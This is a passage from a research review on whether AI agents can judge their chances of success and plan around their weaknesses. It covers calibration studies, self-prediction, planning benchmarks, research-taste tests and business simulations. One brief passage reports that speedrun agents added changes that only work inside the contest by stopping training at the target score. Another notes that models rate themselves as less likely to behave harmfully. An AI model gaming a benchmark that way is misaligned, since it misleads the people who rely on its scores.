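u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p)/p] · [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

With a threshold of 70%, for example, gaining the next dollar is worth only 0.43 times as much as keeping the last one. Barkan and colleagues used such equations to work out a utility function for each model. Every function rose with profit, as it should for a rational agent, but this follows automatically because (1 − p)/p is positive for any threshold p between 0 and 1. The evidence of rationality is how consistently the models kept to their thresholds.

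They also found that every model was risk-averse, which in this calculation means that its thresholds were above 50%. Alternatively, the models may have allowed for some of their overconfidence when choosing but not when stating their estimates. Either way, the models' bad decisions came mostly from bad estimates, not from ignoring those estimates. This is encouraging for planning because better estimates should lead to better choices.

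In the last experiment, models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs a fault in a real software project. A model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the model became familiar with the problem. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which helped discrimination at first, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step.

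The first two experiments suppressed the models' written reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving an estimate that was meant to come first. This may have made the estimates worse than they would be in normal use. On the longer tasks, where reasoning was allowed, the reasoning models did no better than the others, though their reasoning budgets were modest. The newest models tested were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several newer generations have since replaced.

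### Tests on the models of 2026

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. A second agent, built on the same model, judged the chance of success before, during and after the work. *Blind Spots* (2026) examines estimates that agents made before taking any action on command-line tasks. *AgentTime* (2026) compares the scores that models gave their own finished programs with the results of hidden tests. The newest study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis and then try to settle them.

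| Source | Model | When it estimated | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues (February) | GPT-5.2-Codex | After | 38 too high |
| Kaddour and colleagues (February) | Gemini 3 Pro | After | 55 too high |
| Kaddour and colleagues (February) | Claude Opus 4.5 | After | 34 too high |
| *Blind Spots* (October) | GLM-5.2 | Before | 13 to 15 too high |
| *Blind Spots* (October) | Qwen3.5-9B | Before | 38 to 41 too high |
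| *AgentTime* (October) | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | After | About 20 too high |
| *AgentTime* (October) | Claude Opus 5 | After | Usually more than 10 too low |
| Khaitan and colleagues (November) | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Before | 51 too high |

The tasks in the table differ too much to show whether newer models are better calibrated. Difficulty alone affects calibration. In *Blind Spots*, every model lowered its estimates on the harder of two task sets, but by less than its success rate fell.

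Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5 underrated its work. It gave itself 86% on two programs that actually scored 99.5% and 96.7%. On the same kind of work, GPT-5.6 Sol gave scores in the mid-90s to several programs that scored below 50%. Not all language models are therefore overconfident, although a model that underrates its finished work may not underrate its chances before it starts.

In the best recent test of estimates made in advance, Khaitan and colleagues asked a model to list 100 open problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, then removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved nine. Its ranking of the problems was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance (23.5%), compared with five of the other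 70 (7.1%).

Whether a higher threshold would be enough depends on how the cost of a failed attempt compares with the value of a solution. If the two were equal, the model would lose by attempting even those 17 problems. But a new theorem may be worth far more than a failed attempt costs, and then a mathematician can use the ranking to decide where to spend a limited budget.

The model probably looked more overconfident because of how it chose the problems. Even if a model's estimates are unbiased across all problems, they will be too optimistic for the ones it picks because their estimates are high. An agent that chooses its own projects is subject to the same bias. There were also only nine successes, and they were not independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

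High estimates often came from treating a plausible route as a finished proof. One conjecture with an estimate of 90% turned into a set of inequalities that the model could not prove. Kaddour and colleagues saw something similar in software. For a change to a web browser's dark mode, the agent that judged the task in advance gave a 45% chance of success and identified a setting that would be hard to get right. The agent that saw the completed code found it sensible and gave 82%, but the code failed.

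All three models separated successes from failures slightly better when judging in advance than when judging the finished work. For Claude Opus 4.5, the AUROC was 0.64 before and 0.55 after. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but seeing the solution didn't clearly help. Gemini 3 Pro's advance estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank the tasks.

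Estimates made during a task can become better calibrated while getting worse at discriminating between success and failure. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through the work and 17% at three quarters, somewhat below the true success rate of 27%. Although the average moved much closer to the true rate, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, because confidence dropped about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed. An agent that quit when its confidence fell would have abandoned runs that were going to succeed along with those that were going to fail.

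Asking a different model for its estimate may not help much. Before the work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models were mostly optimistic about the same tasks.

### Whether the estimates are about the model itself

A model could predict its failures from a general idea of what AI systems find hard, without knowing anything specific about itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, designed a study to distinguish this general knowledge from self-knowledge. They measured how often nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, behaved in certain ways across nine sets of tests. In one set, they recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many academic subjects. They then asked each model to predict its own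 rates, and asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

Correlation measured how well the predictions tracked behaviour, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But asking the same questions about AI agents in general gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. A model's answers fitted its own behaviour barely better than they fitted that of other models (0.27 against 0.25).

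The one clear effect of putting "you" in the question was to make the answers more flattering. Models' predictions of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a test of ability, the wording raised their predictions. This bias could contribute to overconfidence, so an agent might plan better by asking how likely a typical AI system is to fail at a task.

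Most of these tests concern behaviour such as lying under pressure or breaking a policy, which a model may have been trained to deny. The test of ability is more relevant to planning, but only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in its results was specific to individual models, because models largely find the same academic subjects hard. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions of their own performance had a correlation of 0.43 with their actual performance, compared with 0.83 for the average performance of the other models.

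An agent doesn't need to assess itself to predict weaknesses that most models share. A table of other models' results would be a better guide than its own judgment. This supports the proposal by Morris and colleagues to give agents profiles of what different models do well. A weakness that only one model has is harder to predict, because neither general knowledge nor other models' results will reveal it.

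Blandfort and Pawar found that frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably more accurate about themselves than smaller ones, though the uncertainty is wide enough to hide a modest gain. Showing a model its own record helped a little, raising the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. A separate model given the same record reached 0.28, so having produced the behaviour gave a model no advantage in interpreting it.

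### Errors that are visible inside the model

A model might also hold information about an error that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested for this with arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and let the model continue. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a network as it runs, to detect which problems contained a planted error.

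The probe detected the planted errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. When asked to state their confidence on a scale, the models gave only two values and were wrong about equally often at both. So their stated confidence was missing information that the probe, a simple classifier, could read from the network.

But the same probe could barely predict whether the final answer would be wrong. Its signal was much the same whether the model carried a planted error forward or recovered from it. Reading a network's internal state would therefore not tell an agent whether it will fail, though it might tell the agent where to check. Repairing the error is a separate ability. Goel and colleagues tested only small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and frontier models could differ. A probe can also find a pattern that the model doesn't use, so it may be too strong to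 say that the model "knows" about the error.

### Comparison with people

People misjudge their abilities too, and the evidence on whether models are worse is mixed. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people, split equally among engineers, doctoral students and high-school students. In one task, the models and people gave an answer and a confidence level, and in another they said whether they knew how to solve a problem. The weakest group of people beat the median model by 18.1% on monitoring their own thinking and by 50.6% on self-awareness.

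The second figure overstates how much people and models differ in predicting their own failures. People's self-awareness score covered only two abilities. One was recognizing their own writing, and Li and colleagues set people's score for it at 100% after a pilot test. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also from 2025 or earlier.

Barkan and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2025 experiment by Trent Cash and others. On trivia and the interpretation of hand-drawn pictures, models distinguished the questions they would get right from those they would get wrong about as well as people did, or better. Nobody seems to have compared how well models and skilled people estimate their chances on long tasks in those people's field, though that comparison would matter most for agents. Barkan and colleagues left it out because it would have been far too expensive.

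### Training a model to expect failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested whether rewarding accurate estimates improves them, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in text-based games and a simulated online shop. At each step, the agent stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. Training rewarded it according to

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. For an agent with a 30% chance, stating 90% earns 0.43 on average and stating 30% earns 0.79, so bluffing doesn't pay.

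In a simulated household, an agent that learned from its own attempts reduced the average gap between its confidence and its actual success from 0.42 to below 0.12, without getting worse at the tasks. Its ability to distinguish successes from failures in the first few steps improved much less, with AUROC rising by 0.05 to 0.10. The agent learned to recognize from the start which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. An agent needs the first skill to choose a different approach in advance, and the second would help it decide when to give up on an attempt.

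Some apparent foresight in experiments like this only reflects how far the attempt has progressed. When Hathidara trained the agent on recorded attempts, its AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.85 across environments. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored about 0.79 to 0.86 and beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. The agent's confidence was still somewhat informative after Hathidara controlled for these two factors, but less than the raw scores suggest.

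*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that training a model to judge its own ability can change that ability. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar problem when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. A model trained to know its limits in programming may therefore need separate training to know its limits in reading clocks.

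### Forecasting the world

AI systems have become very good at forecasting world events, so a general difficulty with probabilities doesn't explain these results. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is well within chance. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July from a separate contest against people with exceptional forecasting records.

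The comparison is not quite fair to models that are predicting themselves. The near tie came from combining the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, and four professionals beat every individual bot. Most experiments on self-prediction asked a single model for a number, without a harness designed to produce good forecasts, so some of the difference may come from the extra effort put into the bots.

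The rest may come from the information available. An election forecaster has polls and past results, but a model predicting whether it will fix a certain bug usually has no record of how it did on similar ones. A harness could keep such a record and use it to forecast whether the agent will succeed. Blandfort and Pawar's evidence suggests that a different model might make this forecast at least as well as the one doing the work.

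## How well models plan

An agent that correctly expects to fail at something still has to decide what to do instead. A workaround usually takes high-level planning, to pick another approach, and the ability to put the steps of that approach in an order that works. Researchers test these two skills in very different ways.

### A planning problem with three blocks

A formal planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches that action and the final state meets the goal.

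In Blocksworld, the standard example, an arm moves blocks around on a table. It holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose that block C sits on block A, that B stands alone, and that the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Place B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Place A on B.

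Picking up A first would break a precondition, because C is on top of A. A subtler mistake is to place A on B as soon as A is free. That achieves half of the goal, but A then has to come off again before B can move. Avoiding this detour requires looking a few steps ahead.

Three blocks can be arranged in stacks on a table in 13 ways, and ten blocks in almost 59 million. Classical planning programs, which are decades older than language models, search through such arrangements using formulas that estimate how far each one is from the goal. Another program can check any finished plan one action at a time, so nobody has to judge whether it looks sensible.

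### The claim that language models cannot plan

Early language models did poorly on PlanBench, a set of planning problems that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023. Their plans often looked plausible but failed when checked, according to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026). The models did even worse when researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with unrelated words but left the rules alone. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their performance on these renamed problems collapsed entirely. Renaming makes no difference to a planning program, which never uses the meanings of the names. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and others argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can propose plans for a separate program to verify.

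In June 2025, researchers at Apple made a related case against reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested the models on four puzzles that they could enlarge one step at a time, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved the small versions but almost none beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method barely helped.

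Critics replied that some of these failures came from the test. Moving n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen discs need 32,767. Alex Lawsen argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that models had run into limits on the length of their answers. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for fifteen discs, models could write it. Lawsen also pointed out that Apple's river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three, so some of the recorded failures were on unsolvable puzzles.

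These are good objections to the results on the largest puzzles, but they don't explain all the results. One model could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that needs 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing puzzle that can be solved in only 11.

### Language models against planning programs

The best models of 2026 can match specialized planning programs on many problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with a 2026 model) tested both on 360 new problems in eight domains. Its Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and shortest plans of up to 16 steps in PlanBench. The models had no tools, and any valid plan counted, however long. The planning programs had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The best of them was Scorpion Maidu, which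 had won a track of the most recent International Planning Competition.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Plan length is also less of an obstacle than it was. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

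Models' planning ability is also jagged. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in a domain called Spanner, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In another domain, Rovers, Gemini solved only 16 of 45, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions many times.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* takes the remaining drop on renamed problems as confirmation that models use their knowledge of the world and do not search as a planning program does. That seems too strong for the newest models. The drop shows that meaningful names help, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems without them. In four of the eight domains, its written reasoning shows that it sometimes recognized a familiar puzzle behind the random names. But it lost seven problems in those domains and seven in the other four, so recognition can't explain much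 of its success.

Renaming can still make other reasoning models much worse at planning, especially when the new names are deliberately misleading. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini produced valid plans for 60% of one set of renamed problems. When the researchers asked it to translate the names back into sensible ones, its success rate rose to 98%, so the model could undo the renaming but did not do so reliably without being told to.

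Planning programs still need far less computation than language models, since they run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds. They are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. But *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems and all 48 in Gripper, a domain about a robot that carries balls between rooms, while the well-known planning program Fast Downward solved 13 and 7. The researchers had picked problems that would be hard for planning programs and stopped the programs after five minutes, so the test is weak evidence about typical problems. It does show that a language model can solve some problems that a planning program fails to solve in that time.

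### Judging what is reachable

A planner has to know which actions are possible now and also what it can ever reach from here. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, present evidence that these are separate abilities. They gave models 1,040 questions of eight types, such as whether an action is allowed, what state it leads to, and whether a given fact could ever become true. They then compared statistical models of the right and wrong answers. The best fit assumed two abilities, with the chance of a correct answer given by

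p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question requires, and σ turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on the first and a 20% chance on the second answers correctly only 19% of the time.

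Larger models were better at tracking single actions and their immediate effects, and reasoning at length also helped. Neither did much to improve how well models judged what is reachable and what any successful plan must pass through. Giving models files to list visited states and dead ends helped little. Seven of the eight models that could use such files were no more accurate overall than with ordinary written reasoning.

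The evidence for two abilities is modest. Assuming two abilities instead of one raised the accuracy of predictions on held-out answers from 84.7% to 86.1%. The models tested were also small and open, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the second ability may have improved in frontier models. If it hasn't, an agent could carry out a long plan without making an illegal move and still not notice that its goal had become impossible.

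### Planning first and acting step by step

In an October 2026 study, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested models that had to act instead of just writing a plan. They described 50 tasks in plain English, ten of them impossible, and kept a formal version of each so that a program could check every action. The tasks covered three domains from the planning literature and two new ones, in which models assigned internet traffic to servers or patients to hospital beds.

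In the offline condition, a model read the description and returned either a complete plan or a statement that the task was impossible. In the online condition, an agent took actions one at a time and could look at the current state, or at the rules for each action, at any time. Any action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the attempt. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues imposed this rule because such an action could do harm in a hospital, for example.

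In principle, the online condition is no harder than the offline one. An agent can collect the whole task description in four calls, write the plan it would have written offline, carry it out, and submit, which takes T + 5 calls for a plan of T actions. The agents had a budget of at least 20 calls and at least three times the length of the shortest plan, which was enough for every successful plan in the offline condition. The environment therefore doesn't explain why an agent would do worse online than the same model does offline.

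All four models did worse online. GPT-4o had the best result in both settings, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks offline, with a prompt to reason step by step, and 40% online. Some of that gap comes from trying six prompting methods offline but only three agent designs online. A fairer comparison is between the 57.5% GPT-4o solved offline when simply asked for a plan and the 40% it solved online with the most basic agent design. The other three models also did worse with the basic agent than with the plain request.

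Illegal actions ended about two thirds of the online attempts at solvable tasks and were the immediate cause of 84% of the failures. Checking the state would have exposed most of these errors, but agents did so before only 7.3% of their actions, despite instructions to check when unsure. They never checked it in 58% of the attempts in which they took at least one action.

The lack of checking can't fully explain the agents' worse results, because the offline planners couldn't check anything and still did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think it's more likely that the agents committed to each action before they had a complete plan and relied on beliefs about the state that they rarely tested. If so, a harness could help by requiring a full plan before the first action. It could also block illegal actions automatically, although nobody knows whether these agents would have recovered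 after being blocked.

Having the model review its own actions did not help. In one design, a second call to the same model approved or rejected each proposed action. With this reviewer, illegal actions ended 66% of attempts, compared with 67% without it, and many more attempts ran out of calls. The reviewer saw the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state, so it had little to add.

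Models were also poor at recognizing impossible tasks. They identified them in 32 of 360 attempts, and wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440. These results would be expected if models follow the rules for single actions better than they judge what is reachable. They could also reflect a habit of always supplying a plan, as with the models that named the obstacle at the car wash and then gave directions anyway.

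The four models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, all several generations old. The researchers chose models without built-in reasoning because the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for such models. Current models might well plan before acting without being told to. The rule about illegal actions also removes the main advantage of acting step by step, the chance to learn from a mistake. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that an environment that only reported the error would favour the online agents.

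### Choosing which experiments to run

No program can check whether a high-level plan is right, so tests have to compare a model's choices with people's. Research is a convenient setting because it consists largely of such choices. *TastyBench* divides this judgement into strategic taste, which is choosing a good problem, and tactical taste, which is deciding how to approach it and what to conclude from the results.

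*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the tactical part with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one H100, an AI chip. The 24 human experts had the same coding agent and budget, but could not use AI to help choose experiments.

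The main measure is a compute multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores and divide the computing time the expert needed to reach it by the time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. On each task, the model was compared with the best of at least two expert attempts, not with the best of all 24 experts on every task. The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

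Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. Final scores, measured against the experts' results, have doubled about every 15 months since 2023. Recent models therefore reach a good result much sooner, but their final results are improving at the same pace as before.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly by having models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Guessing that each experiment would score the same as the one before gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed about half of that gap. Better forecasts save computing time, since there is no need to run an experiment whose outcome is already clear.

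More thinking may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Claude Opus 5 that had to keep reasoning while its experiments ran. In advance, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, although this difference could be due to chance.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to pack several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually made a single change per experiment.

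None of the models' submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human submissions did either, which weakens this as evidence that the models lack imagination. With one chip and 40 hours, combining known methods was probably the sensible choice.

### Improving a program that experts have already improved

Earlier models looked much less impressive on the NanoGPT speedrun, a problem that people had been working on for two years. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes between May 2024 and April 2026. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had six models start from a March 2026 record and gave each up to $10,000 for computing and model costs.

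METR summarizes the results with an expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to be the better value below it and people above it. From interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI judge, METR put the human cost of a 1% speedup at roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500. If an agent has achieved a speedup of g(x) percent after spending x dollars, its horizon is the x at which

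g(x) = x / 2,500

Claude Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300, which corresponds to a speedup of 1.3%, and GPT-5.5's was $2,300. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was random variation that disappeared when METR ran their programs again. For comparison, METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% speedup cost people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. The improvement itself, about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 over its whole run, doesn't depend on that estimate.

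The agents' choices of what to try are more informative about planning. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, most of them different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said that the changes would be less useful for other models. Some changes stopped training as soon as the program reached the target, which works only in the contest. But the maintainer called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data the "coolest one". The agent had found it by measuring where its program spent time. Human contributors also spent most of their hours on ideas that failed, so a low success rate isn't unique to the models.

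The contrast with TasteVal is more likely to come from how much work had already been done on each problem than from newer models. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, and its multiplier of 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78) was close to the experts'. TasteVal's tasks were new, so standard methods could still bring large gains. On NanoGPT, people had already tried most of those methods, and the program already included some earlier AI contributions. An agent that is good at choosing among known methods will do well on new problems but run out of ideas on ones where those methods have already been tried.

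Newer models seem to get further. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks 18 models on a version of the contest that focuses on the optimizer, the part of a training program that adjusts the model's parameters. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap the ranking measures, Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and Opus 4.8 closed 39.4%. These results can't be converted into expenditure horizons without figures for human cost.

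### Running a business

Business simulations test whether a model can keep to a sensible course over months of simulated time. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. None of these tasks is difficult, but the agent has to keep them consistent for a very long time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with roughly $840 for the one person who tried, but every model had some runs that failed. Typically, the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then drifted into some irrelevant activity. It rarely got back to selling. These failures did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a shortage of memory was probably not the main cause.

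Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025 that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 at the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000. By that estimate, the models of early 2026 could stay in business but earned far less than a good strategy would. However, the final balance doesn't show whether a model chose a bad strategy or carried out a good one carelessly, and a simulated market may reward tricks that would fail with real customers.

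### A good engineer and a bad strategist

Knight Lee (2024) argued in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* that the first AI system with general human-level abilities might surpass people at engineering but remain worse at strategy, because AI developers can only train what they can evaluate. They can test an engineering design quickly, but to evaluate a long-term strategy they would have to let the system make decisions and wait years for the results. Evolution selected people on such results over hundreds of thousands of years, and it selected much more strongly for judgement than for the ability to design a jumbo jet.

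In a comment, Seth Herd objected that people don't learn wisdom by waiting either, but mostly from stories of others' successes and failures, which an AI system can read too. Knight Lee accepted this in part, but replied that the stories people pass on are a biased sample and that it takes some wisdom to learn from them. Knight Lee had also allowed that a system with mediocre strategic instincts could still make excellent decisions by thinking for much longer.

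TasteVal counts against a simple version of this view. Deciding which experiment to run next is not engineering in Knight Lee's sense, and Opus 5.5 did it more efficiently than experts. But this kind of judgement gets quick feedback, since each experiment returned a score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores, so the result probably overstates the model's disadvantage. Still, the drop is in the direction you would expect from Knight Lee's reasoning.

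How well a model chooses what to work on is harder to score. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research, with experienced researchers' preferences as the answers. Although Anthropic looked for cases on which people agree, it estimates that human researchers match those answers only 77% of the time. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose points for disagreeing with them. Knight Lee's argument relies on this difficulty of evaluation, but the difficulty doesn't show how well models choose.

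A related contrast may exist within a single model. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* describes Opus 5 as very good at thinking locally and less good at thinking globally. It does excellent work on a part of a project assigned by another model, but can go off track when put in charge. Zvi speculates that Anthropic's training concentrated on assigned tasks of this kind. If so, the weakness would come more from Anthropic's training choices than from a general limit.

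The results fit Knight Lee's reasoning better than the slogan about engineers and strategists. The best models can choose well, even outside engineering, when they soon learn whether they chose correctly. There is weaker evidence that they do worse without such feedback. If they do, the weakness matters for research directions and business strategy, but much less for an agent looking for another way to pass a test.

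None of these studies measures choices whose results take years to appear, or compares the outcomes of problems chosen by a model with those of problems chosen by an expert. The studies also leave out the planner's own weaknesses. In Blocksworld, an arm that is allowed to lift a block always succeeds, and in TasteVal, the same coding agent carries out everyone's experiments. An agent planning around its weaknesses has to account for the steps it does badly. Suppose it can reach a goal either with one step that it gets right half the time or with three steps that it gets right 95% of the time each. The three-step route succeeds about 86% of the time (0.95³), but an agent that believes it gets the single step right 90% of the time will take the shorter route, however well it can plan.

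## How a model can work around a weakness

An agent that misreads photographed clocks could write a program, ask someone, or look up when the camera took the picture. It could also keep a note of any reading it has confirmed, so that it never has to read the same clock twice, or decline and leave the entry blank. These five workarounds require different things from the agent.

| Workaround | What the model must recognize | What it must hand over | Whether it can check the result |
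|---|---|---|---|
| Running code instead of calculating or counting | The task is too long or exact to do reliably unaided | A correct program with the right inputs | Often, with a rough estimate or a second program |
| Keeping notes instead of remembering | Which facts it will need after they leave its context window | A note that makes sense without that context | Only against what it can still observe |
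| Asking another model or a person | It lacks something it can't find or work out | A question specific enough to answer | Often not, since it asked because it didn't know |
| Using a method that avoids the weak skill | The goal doesn't require the usual method | Nothing | As well as it can check its other work |
| Declining the task | No available route is good enough | The task, ideally with a reason | No, because nothing comes back |

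A model also needs skill to hand over a task. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a calculator for word problems with very large numbers. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, used it on 97% of the problems and got 2% right. When the researchers limited its calculator use to 20% of the problems, it got 14% right. The calculator made no mistakes, but the model still had to turn each problem into a valid expression and use the answer.

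*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of professional computer work, names graphical software as the main tool for about a third of its public tasks. It reports that agents mostly did these tasks by typing commands and writing scripts. This avoids clicking on a screen, which models have often done badly, so the agents may have been working around a weakness. But they also lacked specialized knowledge of the intended software, and they may simply have been used to writing scripts.

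### Planned workarounds and trained habits

A model that always counts letters with code may not know that it counts badly without it. If developers reward correct answers during training, and code produces them more often, the model will learn to write code whenever it sees a counting question. On familiar questions, this habit looks the same as a planned workaround. The difference appears when the model has a weakness it had no chance to develop a habit for, or when it keeps using a workaround it no longer needs.

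Comparing two models, only one of which misreads an unfamiliar typeface, could show whether models plan their workarounds or just habitually use whatever tools they are given. Both would get a text-recognition tool and see the grades for a few of their own answers. If they plan, the model that misreads the typeface should start using the tool, mainly for the characters it gets wrong, while the other should not use it. If they are only following a habit, both should use it about equally.

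Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with ordinary questions in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They asked four small open models each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that model if it failed even once. They then offered the models a calculator for arithmetic and a search engine for factual questions. The models made the wrong choice about using the tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual ones.

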